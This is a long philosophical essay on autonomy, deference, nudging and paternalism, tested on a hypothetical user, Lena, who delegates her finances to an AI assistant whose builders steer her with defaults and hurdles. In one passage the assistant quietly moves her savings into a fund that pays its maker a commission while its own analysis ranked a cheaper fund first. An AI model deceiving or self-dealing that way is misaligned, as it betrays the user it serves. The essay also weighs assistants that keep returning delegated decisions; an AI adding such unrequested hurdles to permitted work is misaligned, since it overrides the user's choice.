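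The definition would be useless if it covered everyone who takes advice or loves somebody. Garnett first considers medical advice. A patient who follows a prescription relies on the doctor's judgement about his health, and her wishes matter to him only because they usually agree with that judgement. Suppose she recommends medicine X and leaves the room, and he reads on her screen that she has a vendetta against him. She wants him to take X because it will harm him, and she judges Y to be best for his condition. If he still trusts her expertise, he will take Y.

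Garnett makes the same kind of distinction for love. A woman whose elderly father wants to move in with her might agree because he wants it, or because she thinks it would be best for him. If she learns that his needs are too complex for her to manage at home, she will still take him in out of obedience, but if she is acting from care she will look for a good nursing home. A caring daughter still considers his wishes, since refusal may hurt him badly, but she weighs them as part of his interests. A wife who puts her husband's interests far above her own, and gets nothing similar back, may be in an unjust marriage, but Garnett doesn't think she has lost her autonomy. Otherwise he would have to say the same of a devoted parent with a baby.

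One could object that if the Deferential Wife freely chose her marriage and could change her ways tomorrow, nobody seems to rule her but herself. Garnett replies with the example of a woman who has always dreamt of serving her country and enlists in wartime. In a combat zone she has to follow orders, and she can't leave because the army shoots deserters. She has very little control over her days, yet she is living the life she chose. Using terms from the political philosopher Clare Chambers, Garnett says the soldier has second-order autonomy, because she decided what kind of life to lead, but lacks first-order autonomy, because she doesn't decide the particular matters within it. She is "autonomously nonautonomous", and on his account so is the Deferential Wife.

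Garnett thinks the loss matters even if the person autonomously wanted it, though some philosophers would disagree. He gives the example of a young man who longs to be an architect but takes over the family farm because his father tells him to and he thinks sons should obey. The man never decides that he was wrong, though he often thinks about the other life. He has more control than someone forced onto the farm at gunpoint, but Garnett thinks he is less the author of his life than if he had chosen his own career. Garnett compares him to a novelist who freely decides to build a book on somebody else's plot, and so shares the authorship with that person.

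Garnett regards this as a harm that other goods can outweigh, so a deferential life may still be better overall than some independent ones. He also points out that a person who wants to be subject to someone else's will faces a dilemma. If she gets her wish, someone else directs her life, and if she doesn't, she has to make her own way against her will. He concludes that people committed to autonomy should try to dismantle dispositions to defer, for example by not teaching daughters to defer to men. He leaves open whether the state may take part. His argument supports changing how people come to want such lives more clearly than it supports denying them to people who already want them.

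### Trusting an assistant and deferring to it

Lena has an assistant designed to pursue her aims. When it moves her savings to another fund, she accepts the move because she thinks it knows more about funds than she does. Suppose she then learns that this fund pays the assistant's maker a commission, and that the assistant's own analysis ranked a cheaper fund first. If she insists on the cheaper fund, she was relying on the assistant's judgement. But she is deferring in Garnett's sense if she stays because the assistant, or its maker, wants her there.

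Garnett's definition also covers deference to a corporate agent, so it doesn't matter here whether an AI system can want anything. The company behind the assistant has preferences about Lena's savings. If it acts on them without telling her, she isn't deferring, because she doesn't know about them. The company is deceiving her, which damages her autonomy in a more familiar way.

Garnett's account doesn't seem to fit Lena, because the Deferential Wife still makes choices, though as her husband wishes, whereas Lena stops making the choices she hands over. This limits what the builders or their critics can conclude from it. Garnett claims only that deference is enough to diminish autonomy, and he says there are many other ways of falling short of it. If Lena trusts the assistant without deferring to it, there is one less reason to think she loses autonomy, but there may be others.

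Trust in an expert also needs something for the expert to be right about. Lena's assistant can be right about when her electricity bill is due and, once she has said how much risk she will accept, about which investments suit her. With charities, it depends on what she has told the assistant. If she has said that she cares most about music teaching for children in her town, it can find out who does that well, and she is trusting its research. If she has said nothing and it picks a donkey sanctuary, she is relying on it to choose the purpose as well. She might still think that it knows more than she does about where money does the most good, and that would be trust of a sort. But if she supports the donkeys only because the assistant chose them, and would have supported lifeboats just as readily if it had chosen those, its choice plays the same role in her giving as the husband's wishes play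 in his wife's guest lists.

Lena might not notice the change. Garnett describes people who do things because somebody else wants them to, but who can always give independent reasons for doing them, sometimes reasons that person supplied. An assistant that explains its decisions well would give Lena such reasons every month. Agreeing with it twelve times in a row doesn't prove that she is deferring, because a good assistant should often be right. Garnett would look at what her choices respond to over time. If she never overrules the assistant, and her sister's sensible objections make no difference to her, she has probably begun to defer.

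People can also look deferential when they are following their own plans. Garnett imagines a woman who has always wanted a grand house, expensive clothes and a calendar of charity dinners, and who marries a man who wants a wife to live that way. She looks obedient, but she picked him to fit the life she had already planned, and she would find another husband if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda. Lena in the considered version seems close to this. Her sister may think she does whatever the software decides, but Lena chose the assistant because it would carry out her plans, and she would cancel it if it stopped doing so.

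Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* and a draft paper he circulated with it, reaches a similar view about delegation by a different argument. He thinks that letting someone else choose his retirement savings plan can express his autonomy, because all he wants is a good decision and someone else is more likely to make one. But even if his mother would choose a better romantic partner for him than he would, it matters to him that he make the choice. He recognises that letting her choose would still be his decision, but he doesn't think this removes the concern entirely. He also points out that delegation comes in degrees, since he could ask his mother for advice, ask her for a provisional decision with her reasons, or leave the whole matter to her.

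He considers several explanations of why the two decisions differ. One is that possible partners are good in different ways that can't be ranked on a single scale, so a person's own choice can matter. He finds some merit in this but doesn't think it is the full explanation. If it is even partly right, it helps with Lena's request, because charities are also good in ways that are hard to rank, and a gift to a hospice might be no better or worse than one to a school. Her electricity bill involves no such variety, and most investment decisions are closer to the bill, unless she has views about which industries she wants to own.

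### Whether running one's own life has value in itself

All of this assumes that running one's own life has value. Mikhail Valdman disputes that in *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010). Enoch distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say, from non-alienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments. According to Enoch, Valdman draws much the same distinction but argues that having the final say has no value at all. If Valdman is right, Lena loses nothing merely by letting the assistant decide for her, though she can still end up worse off if it manages her money badly or against her commitments.

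*Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* gives an example that supports the same conclusion. A woman has wrecked her marriage, career and health entirely through her own free choices. When a friend asks whether she can find anything of value in her life, she says there is one thing, that she brought about this disaster herself. Her answer sounds absurd, but it shouldn't if making one's own choices is valuable regardless of how they turn out.

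The example is less damaging than it looks. If autonomy has value only in the pursuit of something good, a position Enoch considers in his draft, there is no reason to expect it to console a person whose choices were all bad. Lena's case is different because she is choosing among decent funds and decent charities.

Enoch's reply to Valdman relies on examples in which making the decision oneself seems to matter. In one, Enoch is committed to a diet for his health and his family, but gives in to a fancy dessert, and his son takes it away. His life now fits his deep commitments better than if he had eaten it, but if he was insisting on having the dessert, he has lost something, because the decision was no longer his. Enoch also points to a scene from the television comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and challenges anyone who sides with Valdman to watch it and deny that the hostess's autonomy is compromised.

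The dessert example is convincing, but it concerns someone who loses control against his will. Lena hands over control voluntarily for a year and can take it back. One can agree with Enoch that the son wrongs his father, or at least deprives him of something, without thinking that the father would lose as much if he had asked his son to order for him. Enoch presumably agrees, given what he says about pension plans. So his reply defends the value of having the final say without showing that Lena gives it up. If anyone in her story resembles the son, it is an assistant that keeps asking her to make decisions she has told it to make.

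Critics of the builders can't simply side with Valdman either. If having the say over her money has no value for Lena, having the say over who manages it may also have no value. Overriding her request would then be bad only if it left her worse off or out of step with her commitments. The critics could reply that autonomy also limits what other people may do to her, whether or not it makes her life better. Enoch mentions this role but mostly sets it aside. Still, anyone who thinks Lena's say is worthless to her needs to explain why the builders must respect it.

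### What Lena keeps and what she loses

So in the considered version, Lena's request is an exercise of her autonomy, as premise 2 says. She decides what kind of life to lead, and nothing in Mill or Garnett shows that this decision isn't hers. Because she can cancel, she keeps the final say, at least while she remembers that she has it and cancelling stays easy. She also still lives by her commitments to the extent that the assistant knows them.

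She does stop deciding particular matters. Delegating the bills takes away almost none of her autonomy, just as a novelist who hires a typist is still the author. Delegating the investments may take away a little more. Delegating the gifts can take away a good deal, because choosing among good causes is more like working out the plot. If she gives the assistant no aims to follow, somebody else will have decided what her gifts are for.

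Premise 3 is harder to accept as it stands. Garnett thinks that the choice of a deferential life may deserve the respect we generally give to autonomous choices, but that the loss of first-order autonomy still matters after someone has chosen it. If he is right on both points, Lena's request can settle who should decide about her gifts, and the builders can still have a reason, based on her own autonomy, to regret it. It would make sense for them to want her to keep choosing her charities. But making her do so would mean overriding her decision about her life as a whole, and it would take up evenings she had meant to spend with her choir.

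## What a nudge does to the autonomy of the person nudged

Premise 4 of the charge is that the default bypasses Lena's request instead of giving her reasons against it. Whether this is true depends on how defaults influence people and on what Lena has said by the time the default takes effect.

### How a default works

Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* names three common explanations of why people stay with a default. The first is ease, because switching takes effort, if only a form or a phone call. The second is endorsement, because people assume that whoever set the default recommends it. The third is endowment, because people treat the default as something they already have, so leaving it feels like a loss, which usually bothers them more than an equal gain pleases them. A large meta-analysis by the same researchers, *When and why defaults influence decisions*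 (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), tested whether defaults have a stronger effect when they trigger more of the three, and found partial support. Defaults that people took as a recommendation worked better, but results varied widely, and in two studies the default had a negative effect.

A default bypasses reasoning most clearly when people stick with it because they feel they already have it. Suppose Lena would refuse to swap fund A for fund B if she held A, and would refuse to swap B for A if she held B. Nothing about the funds explains both refusals.

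An implied recommendation is different, because taking advice from someone who knows more is an ordinary way to reason. It can still mislead her if the company chose the default for its own profit, or if a programmer chose it only because something had to go there. Keeping the default to avoid effort can be sensible if two funds are nearly the same and leaving the form unsigned saves ten minutes. But someone who wants to switch and keeps putting it off stays with the default against her own judgement.

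Lena's default, unlike a pension plan's, leaves her with more to do. Wanting to save effort would therefore push her towards the handover, at least once she knows that one sentence would put the assistant in charge. A builder who wants her to keep deciding has to rely on the other two mechanisms. She may feel that handing over would mean losing control she already has. Or she may suppose that the company advises customers to approve their own payments, perhaps because the assistant makes mistakes. If the builders trust the assistant completely and only want her to run her own life, she would be acting on a false belief about the company's advice.

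### Before and after the request

Premise 4 is false in the silent version. Lena hasn't made any request, so an assistant that brings her the electricity bill doesn't bypass one.

In the considered version, Lena has said who should decide, for how long and why. A default is what happens if a person says nothing, so an assistant that goes on bringing her the bills is no longer applying a default, even if the settings page labels it one. If it won't pay them at all, it is refusing her. If it will pay them only after she has confirmed, repeated or renewed her request, it has put a hurdle in her way, though perhaps a low one. In either case, the builders can no longer say that they had to choose some default. Nor is this strictly nudging, since a nudge removes no option and makes none burdensome.

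Even a careful request leaves gaps. Lena asked for a handover of one year. If she says nothing when the year is up, the builders again have no instruction from her, so they can return the decisions to her without circumventing her choice. Ending the handover after a month would contradict what she said. She also mentioned bills, investments and gifts but not loans, so if her sister asks to borrow money in June, the assistant does nothing wrong by asking Lena. Builders could abuse this by treating every unforeseen detail as a gap, until the handover covered almost nothing. A reasonable test is whether the question would surprise her, given what she said.

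The assistant could also answer her request with a nudge in the strict sense. It might ask whether she really wants to "give up control of her finances", with the button for keeping control already highlighted. This is neither a refusal nor much of a hurdle, since she could press the other button just as easily. The wording and the highlighting still influence her without giving her a reason. Premise 4 fits this case exactly, but it doesn't fit a plain notice that she will no longer see trades before they happen, because the notice gives her information she can use.

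Even in the silent version, Lena may have lost some autonomy, though nobody overrode anything she said. She may have made no request because the default kept her from thinking of one. A customer whose assistant asked on the first day who should decide might have handed over her bills at once. Enoch has a theory of how someone could lose autonomy this way.

### The missing "because"

In a December 2024 paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Enoch considers nudges at their best, where nobody removes an option, threatens or lies, and the nudge serves the person's own aims. He thinks even these fall short of an ideal. He imagines a man who knows that his partner is more agreeable after a good meal, so he waits until after dinner to bring up their holiday. She agrees to the destination he wanted, and we can add that she will enjoy it more than the one she had in mind. He hasn't coerced her, but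 if they settled nearly everything this way, their relationship would plainly lack something.

The two values that Enoch distinguishes, sovereignty and non-alienation, don't explain what is missing. His main example is a man who keeps kosher out of deep commitment but finds bacon hard to resist. The cafeteria owner knows that people tend to take what they see at eye level, so puts the bacon somewhere else. The man can still easily take it, so he keeps the final say. He eats in line with his commitments, so he is not alienated from what he does. If autonomy consisted only of these two things, the nudge would not reduce his autonomy.

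Enoch finds the missing element by comparing autonomy with archery. An archer may shoot with great skill and still hit the bullseye by luck, perhaps because one gust of wind blew the arrow off course and another blew it back. Her success then isn't due to her skill. Some philosophers explain knowledge in the same way. A person can have a true belief and good grounds for it, yet not have knowledge, if the belief is true because of luck rather than because of those grounds.

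On this view, autonomy also requires that a person live by his commitments because he has the final say. When the man sees the bacon, considers it and leaves it, he meets this condition. If someone asks why he didn't take it, a good answer is that it was up to him and he keeps kosher. After the owner has moved the bacon, a good answer also has to mention the owner. The man still has the final say and still lives by his commitments, but his having the final say no longer explains why he lives by them.

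One could object that every choice has countless causes. A colleague's kind word that morning may have helped him resist, and he wouldn't be in the cafeteria if his parents had never met. Enoch replies that he is concerned with what explains a choice, which depends on what stands out in the context. When asked why a house burned down, we mention the match and not the oxygen, though the fire needed both. This is also why intention matters. If the owner had put the bacon out of sight for some unrelated reason, its position would have had the same effect on the man, but it usually wouldn't stand out in an explanation of his choice, so he would lose little or no autonomy.

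The loss of autonomy comes in degrees. A default that keeps nearly everyone in place causes a larger loss than one that many people leave. An employer who gives her staff good reasons to save, but in a deep voice because people trust deep voices, partly persuades and partly nudges them. Enoch holds that even an open nudge reduces autonomy. A cafeteria with a sign at the door explaining where the salads are, and why, leaves its customers slightly less autonomous than if they had picked the salad for its merits. He says the same of someone who keeps chocolate out of his own office to avoid eating it. But he thinks whether these nudges are wrong depends on what the people involved owe each other, and that nudging oneself, or nudging others openly with their consent, is often not wrong.

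In Enoch's hardest case, someone simply tells the man that a dish contains bacon. The man leaves the dish because of the warning, so the warning too would seem to reduce his autonomy, which would be absurd. Enoch answers that information contributes to a person's reasoning, whereas a nudge arguably bypasses it, and he admits that this is a different condition from the one he has been defending. So the "because" test can't distinguish advice from nudging on its own. This matters for defaults, since people often take them as advice.

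### Whether she decides, and what she decides

Suppose Lena never thinks about who should decide, and six months later she is still choosing her own gifts. In March she picks a hospice over a school. The default helps explain why she is choosing at all, but not necessarily why she picked the hospice. She may have picked it because its nurses looked after her father. The cafeteria nudge affects what ends up on the tray, whereas Lena's default affects who chooses and leaves open what she chooses. Her decision about the hospice can therefore be as much her own as the man's unaided refusal of the bacon.

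A choice someone makes only because of a nudge may still be fully her own, just as jurors' verdicts are their own even though jurors don't usually choose to serve. Enoch briefly mentions a mixed case, in which a travel website plays a short film by default, and the film contains only good arguments for offsetting carbon emissions. The viewer watches because of a nudge, and may then be convinced by the arguments. Enoch treats this as another matter of degree.

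The loss could still spread in practice. A reluctant Lena might approve whichever charity comes first, and then the best explanation of her gift to the hospice would be its place on the list. The assistant also decides which charities to list, in what order and with what descriptions, and each of these decisions can nudge her towards a particular charity. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a dilemma for people who rely on AI systems. They may either lose their agency under too many complex decisions or lose autonomy to choices that somebody else has framed. Builders who leave the gifts to Lena but order the list to suit themselves protect very little of her autonomy.

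How much she loses by still being the one who decides depends on her commitments. If she would want to choose her gifts on reflection, she is like the man with the bacon: she lives as she would wish, and only the "because" is weaker. If she would rather have the evenings for her choir, the default also keeps her from living by her commitments, which is worse. She may also have no view. Enoch discusses a customer whom a shop nudges towards one of two brands of chocolate when she doesn't care which she gets. He thinks the nudge still offends against her autonomy, because it would have cut the connection if she had cared, but that the offence is trivial in trivial cases. Many new users of an assistant probably have no view about who should decide about their bills.

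His point about intention has an odd consequence. Suppose two companies make customers approve each payment by default, one to stop fraud and the other to keep them running their own lives. The defaults have the same effect, but on Enoch's account the second company's customers probably lose more autonomy, because any good explanation of why they still decide would include the company's wish that they do. They lose even more if the default works well. This is the closest his theory comes to supporting the charge that a silent default defeats itself, but it doesn't establish the charge, because he allows that a nudge can increase a person's autonomy overall while falling short of the ideal. The second company can also reduce the loss by telling customers on the first day what it has set and why. Lena would then keep making her own decisions partly because she had read the notice and was content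 with it. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* includes disclosure of intent among the design features that affect whether a default is legitimate.

In the considered version, a nudge that got Lena to withdraw her request would weaken the "because" and also take her away from the life she had planned. The builders might answer that she would at least be deciding more. But in a footnote, Enoch says he has no settled view on whether every exercise of autonomy is valuable. He suggests that autonomy may stop being valuable, or at least stop giving other people reasons to act, when people don't care about their own autonomy or, as in Sunstein's cases, choose not to choose. If he is right, the builders may lose their reason for steering Lena in the version where she has most clearly asked them to stop.

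### Autonomy as a by-product

Enoch's theory seems to imply strange advice. If the man's refusal of the bacon is a greater achievement when he manages it unaided, perhaps the owner ought to put the bacon right in front of him. Builders do something similar when they send Lena her bills so that her finances will be her own work. Enoch replies that making any challenge harder can make meeting it a greater achievement, and that people do sometimes set each other challenges. He adds that other reasons, including reasons of autonomy, can outweigh the reason to make the man's choice harder. The reply he develops furthest is that autonomy, though valuable, should not be our aim.

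In the draft he circulated with the paper, Enoch uses the philosopher Jon Elster's idea that some states are essentially by-products, which people can reach only while trying to do something else. Trying hard to fall asleep tends to keep a person awake, and trying to be spontaneous is close to a contradiction. Enoch adds cases in which people can get what they aim at but spoil it by aiming at it, as when someone seeks out heartache because a life without it would be less rich. He thinks autonomy is often a by-product too, and compares it to excellence, which people achieve by doing other things excellently. A woman who takes a job because she believes in the work helps to write her own life, but there is something misguided about taking it in order to be autonomous.

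This doesn't directly count against the builders. Enoch makes the claim mainly about a person's own autonomy, although in the published paper he extends it "to an extent" to other people's. He also allows that one person's autonomy can give others reasons to act, and that we can pursue a by-product indirectly, as when someone has a drink to become more spontaneous. And he thinks people sometimes have a direct reason to decide for the sake of deciding, for example when they choose their own partner though their mother would choose better.

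So the builders can sensibly have the assistant leave decisions to Lena, provided that she can then think about hospices and schools. They would be more likely to undermine their own aim if the assistant told her each time that it was returning the decision to protect her autonomy, because she might start choosing charities just to have made a choice. Explaining the default once, when she first connects her accounts, would be honest without having this effect.

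### Setting one's ends and achieving them

Some defenders of nudging deny that a nudge like the cafeteria owner's takes away any autonomy. They draw on Kant, who distinguished autonomy, the will's power to give itself a law, from autocracy, the self-mastery needed to act on that law. Applied to everyday life, autonomy means setting one's own ends, and autocracy means achieving them. The man set his end when he committed to keeping kosher. By moving the bacon, the owner helped him achieve it without reducing his autonomy.

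On this view, people who haven't made up their minds are not at much risk either. Their commitments rule out some options and leave many others open, and a choice among the open ones is still theirs even if the layout of a room made the difference. If autonomy required more than this, tiredness, habit and the arrangement of every shop would also destroy it, and hardly anybody would have any. In *The Heteronomy of Choice Architecture* (2015), Chris Mills also denies that choice architecture has to be heteronomous, that is, to subject people to a will other than their own, and he sets out four conditions for avoiding this.

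Enoch says only that the nudged choice is less autonomous than it could have been, and he accepts that people rarely reach the maximum. The objection that he demands too much would be strong against a theory on which any outside influence makes a choice non-autonomous. He also agrees that the man set his end and achieved it, but asks whether he achieved it through his own decision, a question the distinction leaves out. The example of the couple with the holiday suggests that this question matters to more than philosophers, because she also set her own ends and enjoyed the trip.

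A person has the final say over a matter only if what she decides takes effect, so the distinction doesn't help the builders in the considered version. They could say that Lena has set her end and that a monthly renewal notice harms only her autocracy, by making the end harder to achieve. But if the assistant lets Lena form any plan she likes and then fails to carry it out, calling this a loss of autocracy rather than autonomy does her no good.

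### Reasoning well under a nudge

Other critics of nudging, such as Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, hold that anyone who influences people without rational persuasion reduces their control over their own deliberation. Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, responds by looking at how a nudge produces a decision. People often decide by heuristics, rules of thumb that use only a few of the available considerations. One such rule is to do nothing when you lack the information to choose well. A default lets people follow this rule by giving them the option of doing nothing, but the person's own judgement that she knows too little triggers the rule.

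Parmer thinks that someone can reason well in this way on two conditions. First, the rule has to be a good one for the situation, as this one is when an expert has chosen the default. Voting for whichever candidate comes first on the ballot would be a bad rule, because most voters would deny that the order is a reason to vote for anyone. Second, the person has to be able to drop the rule when she has reason to. Parmer compares this to trusting experts, which is generally wise. But a viewer who hears a doctor on television deny that smoking causes lung cancer should stop trusting him if she thinks a tobacco company pays his salary. Parmer knew of no study that had directly tested whether people's own reasons interrupt a nudge in this way.

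This explains much about Lena. In the silent version, she doesn't know how the assistant would invest, so she sensibly leaves things as they are. In the considered version, she has spent a week finding out and no longer thinks she knows too little. The default therefore stops influencing her in this way, and the builders could keep the decisions with her only by some other means, such as a hurdle. It is good that a default that works through a person's own caution stops working once she is informed.

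Parmer doesn't think this fully clears nudging. A grocer might put his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better ones, at much the same price, by the tills. Customers look for something good enough, find it at the entrance and take it. Their reasoning is sound, but the grocer has used it to get them to buy what he wanted. He doesn't need them to be weak or confused, and his plan works even better if they like the snacks. A company could exploit Lena's caution in the same way, by making approval the default so that customers open the app every day and see its advertisements.

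Enoch can accept most of this. He says explicitly that it makes no difference whether a nudge exploits bad reasoning. The partner who is too stubborn before dinner may reason better after it, but waiting until then still arguably offends against her autonomy. Parmer, for whom reasoning well is only one part of autonomy, doesn't claim otherwise. But Parmer's analysis suggests that Enoch is too quick to treat all defaults alike. If Lena stays with a default because she takes it as competent advice, her own judgement explains much of what she does, as the man's does when someone warns him about the bacon. If she stays because giving up control feels like a loss, her judgement explains much less. The same default could therefore reduce one customer's autonomy hardly at all and another's rather more.

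### Becoming someone through one's choices

Sunstein (2015) argues in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that people keep their full agency when they are nudged, because they remain free to choose. This does not answer Christian Schubert's worry in *On the Ethics of Public Nudging*, which is about what people become if they stop using that freedom.

Schubert thinks nudges do little harm to autonomy itself. He adopts an undemanding account by the philosopher Sarah Buss, on which people act autonomously unless something like mania or a self-destructive compulsion has taken over how they form their motives. Moving the bacon doesn't do that. But Buss takes a person's character as given, and Schubert asks how people acquire it. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard and the economist James Buchanan, he answers that they form it through the choices they make over a lifetime,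 on principles they hold. Korsgaard's example of someone who fails to do this is Jeremy, a student who follows one passing impulse after another and never forms a will of his own.

Schubert fears that too much convenience could leave people in a similar state. Those who leave too many choices to others may lose the skill of choosing, and then have to leave even more to others. He thinks people would lose something even if algorithms steered everyone perfectly in line with their own deepest commitments.

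This theory suits the builders better than Enoch's does, because Schubert objects to nudges that discourage active choice, and their nudge encourages it. On his view, the handover looks like a greater danger to Lena than the nudge, particularly if she goes on to hand over much more than her money.

But he also holds that people with limited attention have to leave some decisions to their surroundings. He accepts default pension saving, because it protects people from hardship in old age and doesn't affect their moral integrity, but he is more doubtful about defaults for organ donation. Lena's bills and most of her investments seem closer to the pension, and her gifts closer to organ donation. She is also unlike Jeremy, because she gives up some decisions so that she can run a choir, and choosing its music for a year may do more to make her who she is than comparing funds would. Schubert suggests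 asking of any nudge whether we can understand it as something people have voluntarily handed over. Lena's handover fits that description, but a hurdle that makes the handover harder does not.

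## Reasons that could justify the steering

According to premise 1 of the charge, the builders resist Lena's request for the sake of her autonomy. They could accept this and still defend themselves if protecting autonomy sometimes justifies setting aside one exercise of it. Premise 5 rules out this defence because it forbids promoting a value by a means that fails to honour it. Several writers reject premise 5, at least for autonomy, but they disagree about what interference must achieve to be justified. The builders could also deny premise 1 by saying that they resist her request for the sake of other people.

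### More freedom later

Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) is about laws that coerce people for their own good, such as those that make motorcyclists wear helmets. He found both the welfare objection and the autonomy objection to such laws in Mill. He thought the welfare objection supported only a weak presumption against interfering, since people sometimes misjudge their interests. He thought the autonomy objection was stronger, but noticed that it permits some paternalism, because if choice itself matters, others may have to prevent a choice that would destroy later ones. He drew a narrow principle from Mill's argument against enforcing slavery contracts: others may interfere with a person for her own good only if this keeps "a wider range of freedom" open to her.

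To see how far the principle goes, Dworkin asked what rational people would agree to if they knew that they were sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or upset. He compared their agreement to an insurance policy against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, such as taking an addictive drug. A decision that is merely hard to reverse doesn't qualify. Dworkin could predict that learning chess would take up some of his free time and be hard to give up, but it wouldn't put his whole way of life at risk. He also set two limits on paternalistic laws. The authorities must prove the harm and how likely it is, and they must use the least restrictive means, even if those means cost more or are less convenient.

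Lena is more like the chess player than the drug user. Because she can cancel, stopping the handover would give her hardly any more options next year and would take away her free evenings now. The principle gives the builders a better reason to steer her if the arrangement runs for ten years and she no longer knows where her money is or how to manage it. She could still cancel, but she would have little idea what to do next. Even then, the assistant could keep a clear record and teach her what she had forgotten, which would restrict her much less than refusing the handover or making her renew it every month.

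Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, defended Mill's absolute ban on paternalism against Dworkin. He distinguished freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own affairs and take responsibility for the results. On this view, interference can increase a person's freedom while reducing her autonomy. If a bank stops Lena from spending all her savings on a boat, she can afford many more things next year, but the bank has still made this year's decision for her.

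Arneson's reply depends on what autonomy means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction between freedom, which is the ability to act, and autonomy, which concerns whether a person's desires are independent and authentic. In that sense the bank has reduced Lena's freedom but not her autonomy, since she still wants the boat for her own reasons. The reply works if autonomy includes having the final say. It is then a serious problem for the builders, because they claim to be protecting her autonomy, and extra options can't make up for losing some of it.

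They could answer that Lena will still make more free decisions in total over the coming years. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann (2013), in *Governing [through] Autonomy*, a paper on the moral and legal limits of soft paternalism, reject this way of counting because, they say, it separates autonomy from the person who has it and then uses it against her. Lena would always be only the trustee of her future decisions, and others would respect her for the decisions she might make one day instead of for herself. But she has her reasons now, as the person she currently takes herself to be.

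Some philosophers accept the idea of trusteeship, including Arneson, who later abandoned his earlier position. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he argues that we hold our lives somewhat as a landowner holds land, with a duty to use them well and not waste them. Feinberg, the most thorough modern critic of hard paternalism, had said that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else." Arneson also denies that any right against interference is absolute. Stealing my spare shirt button violates the same right as stealing everything else I own, and paternalism likewise ranges from a seat-belt rule to a theocracy that dictates almost every choice. He thinks it is fanatical to refuse a slight interference that would save someone from an enormous loss.

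This adds to the case against premise 5, which allows no exceptions, but it doesn't help the builders much with Lena. A monthly renewal interferes with her only slightly, but she has little to lose from the handover. Arneson's hardest cases concern people about to throw their lives away for frivolous reasons, whereas Lena wants to run a choir. Even a trustee with a strict duty to look after an estate may hire someone to do the accounts.

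### Deep and shallow autonomy

In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, Sneddon (2001) argues that Dworkin relied on the wrong value. In his view, freedom matters as a means to autonomy, which can be shallow or deep. Someone shows shallow autonomy when she acts on a desire she wants to have, as when she drinks coffee and is happy to want it. Deep autonomy is control over one's life as a whole. It requires her to consider whether her desires are worth having and which values she should judge them by. When the two conflict, Sneddon thinks deep autonomy matters more, so others may limit a shallow choice to protect deep autonomy.

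Sneddon uses this distinction to explain why nobody may sell himself into slavery. The right to run one's life rests on the ability to think about how to live, which nearly every adult has. Someone who sells himself still has that ability, so he can't give up the right merely by deciding to. Even if he agreed, his owner would be treating an equal as an inferior. Sneddon applies the same priority to seat-belt laws, stop signs and fluoride in drinking water. They restrict people's choices but protect the health people need to carry out their plans, which don't include having accidents.

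Builders might welcome this account, since it lets them protect Lena's plans for her life from a passing wish. It works fairly well for the version in which she is tired. When she tells the assistant late at night to deal with everything, she may be acting on a desire she hasn't examined.

The considered version is different, and one of Sneddon's examples counts against the builders. He says a patient who hands control of her treatment to a doctor can be ruling herself without making the particular decisions. Good health helps people run their lives, and a doctor may look after it better than they would. Lena has done much the same with her money. She spent a week considering what to do with her evenings and what she would give up for them, which is closer to deep autonomy than picking a fund in March because the app asked her to. If the builders have to choose between her plan and her monthly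 decisions, Sneddon's ranking puts the plan first.

His account also invites abuse, because builders could call any request they disliked shallow. Sneddon partly guards against this by saying that the right to self-rule depends on having the capacity for it, and that people who use the capacity badly have the same right as everyone else. If so, Lena's haste doesn't by itself entitle anyone to overrule her. On his account, others may overrule her when a choice conflicts with her right to run her life, and a handover she can cancel doesn't take that right away in any of the three versions. He even argues that ending one's life can be an exercise of self-rule, because the right to shape a life need not include a duty to go on living it. If there is no such duty, it is hard to see why Lena should have a duty to go on choosing funds.

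### Becoming a better decision-maker

Builders might care less about who makes this year's decisions than about how well Lena will decide in five years. Binder and Lades (2014), in *Autonomy-enhancing paternalism*, propose judging interventions by their effect on people's ability to decide. Following a later book by Dworkin, they define autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and then accept them or try to change them. They also use the psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, reflective thinking. In their view, a decision is autonomous if the person could take charge of it by reflecting, even if they are content to leave it to intuition. Ordinary nudges aim to improve the outcome of a particular decision, whereas Binder and Lades want to improve how people decide.

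They illustrate the difference with a model of junk food. Suppose someone eats *x* units a week at a price of 1 each, which gives her pleasure *v*(*x*) now and does harm *c*(*x*) to her health later. She does best if she stops when the pleasure of one more unit equals its price plus the harm it does, so *v*′(*x*) = 1 + *c*′(*x*). But she gives future harm only a fraction β of its proper weight, so she stops when *v*′(*x*) = 1 + β*c*′(*x*) and eats more than is good for her.

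Suppose, with invented numbers, that *v*′(*x*) = 9 − *x* and *c*′(*x*) = *x*. She would do best with 4 units, but if β is 0.6 she eats 5. Her cafeteria could correct this by displaying the food so badly that each unit seems about a third less enjoyable than it is, and she would then eat 4. Her behaviour would look perfectly rational, but only because two errors cancelled out, and she would be unlikely to notice either. If she moved to a cafeteria without the nudge, she would eat 5 again, or 6 if she had also lost the habit of resisting and β had fallen to one third. Helping her to take the future seriously, which raises β towards 1, would bring her close to 4 in both cafeterias.

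Binder and Lades admit that it is an empirical question whether nudges weaken people in this way. They cite an experiment by de Haan and Linde in which good defaults led people to follow random ones later.

On these grounds they like simplification most, because it restricts people least. Their example is the American government's replacement of its food pyramid with a picture of a divided plate. They approve of shortening a list of pension funds if people also learn that a longer list exists, of telling people about their own biases, and of cooling-off periods, in which people can reverse an impulsive decision. They also accept requiring people to choose, which they concede is coercive, because it can alert people to a decision they would otherwise have missed. They are suspicious of suggested savings rates that come with no explanation, and of many defaults, because people may learn to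 rely on whatever somebody else has set.

A default that keeps decisions with Lena doesn't fit easily into this ranking. Unlike a pension default, it gives her decisions to make, much as required choice would. But if she keeps the default only because she never gets round to changing it, it works through the inertia that Binder and Lades distrust. They also warn that too many forced choices wear people out and drive them back to quick, intuitive decisions. Forty approvals a month might therefore make her worse at making decisions.

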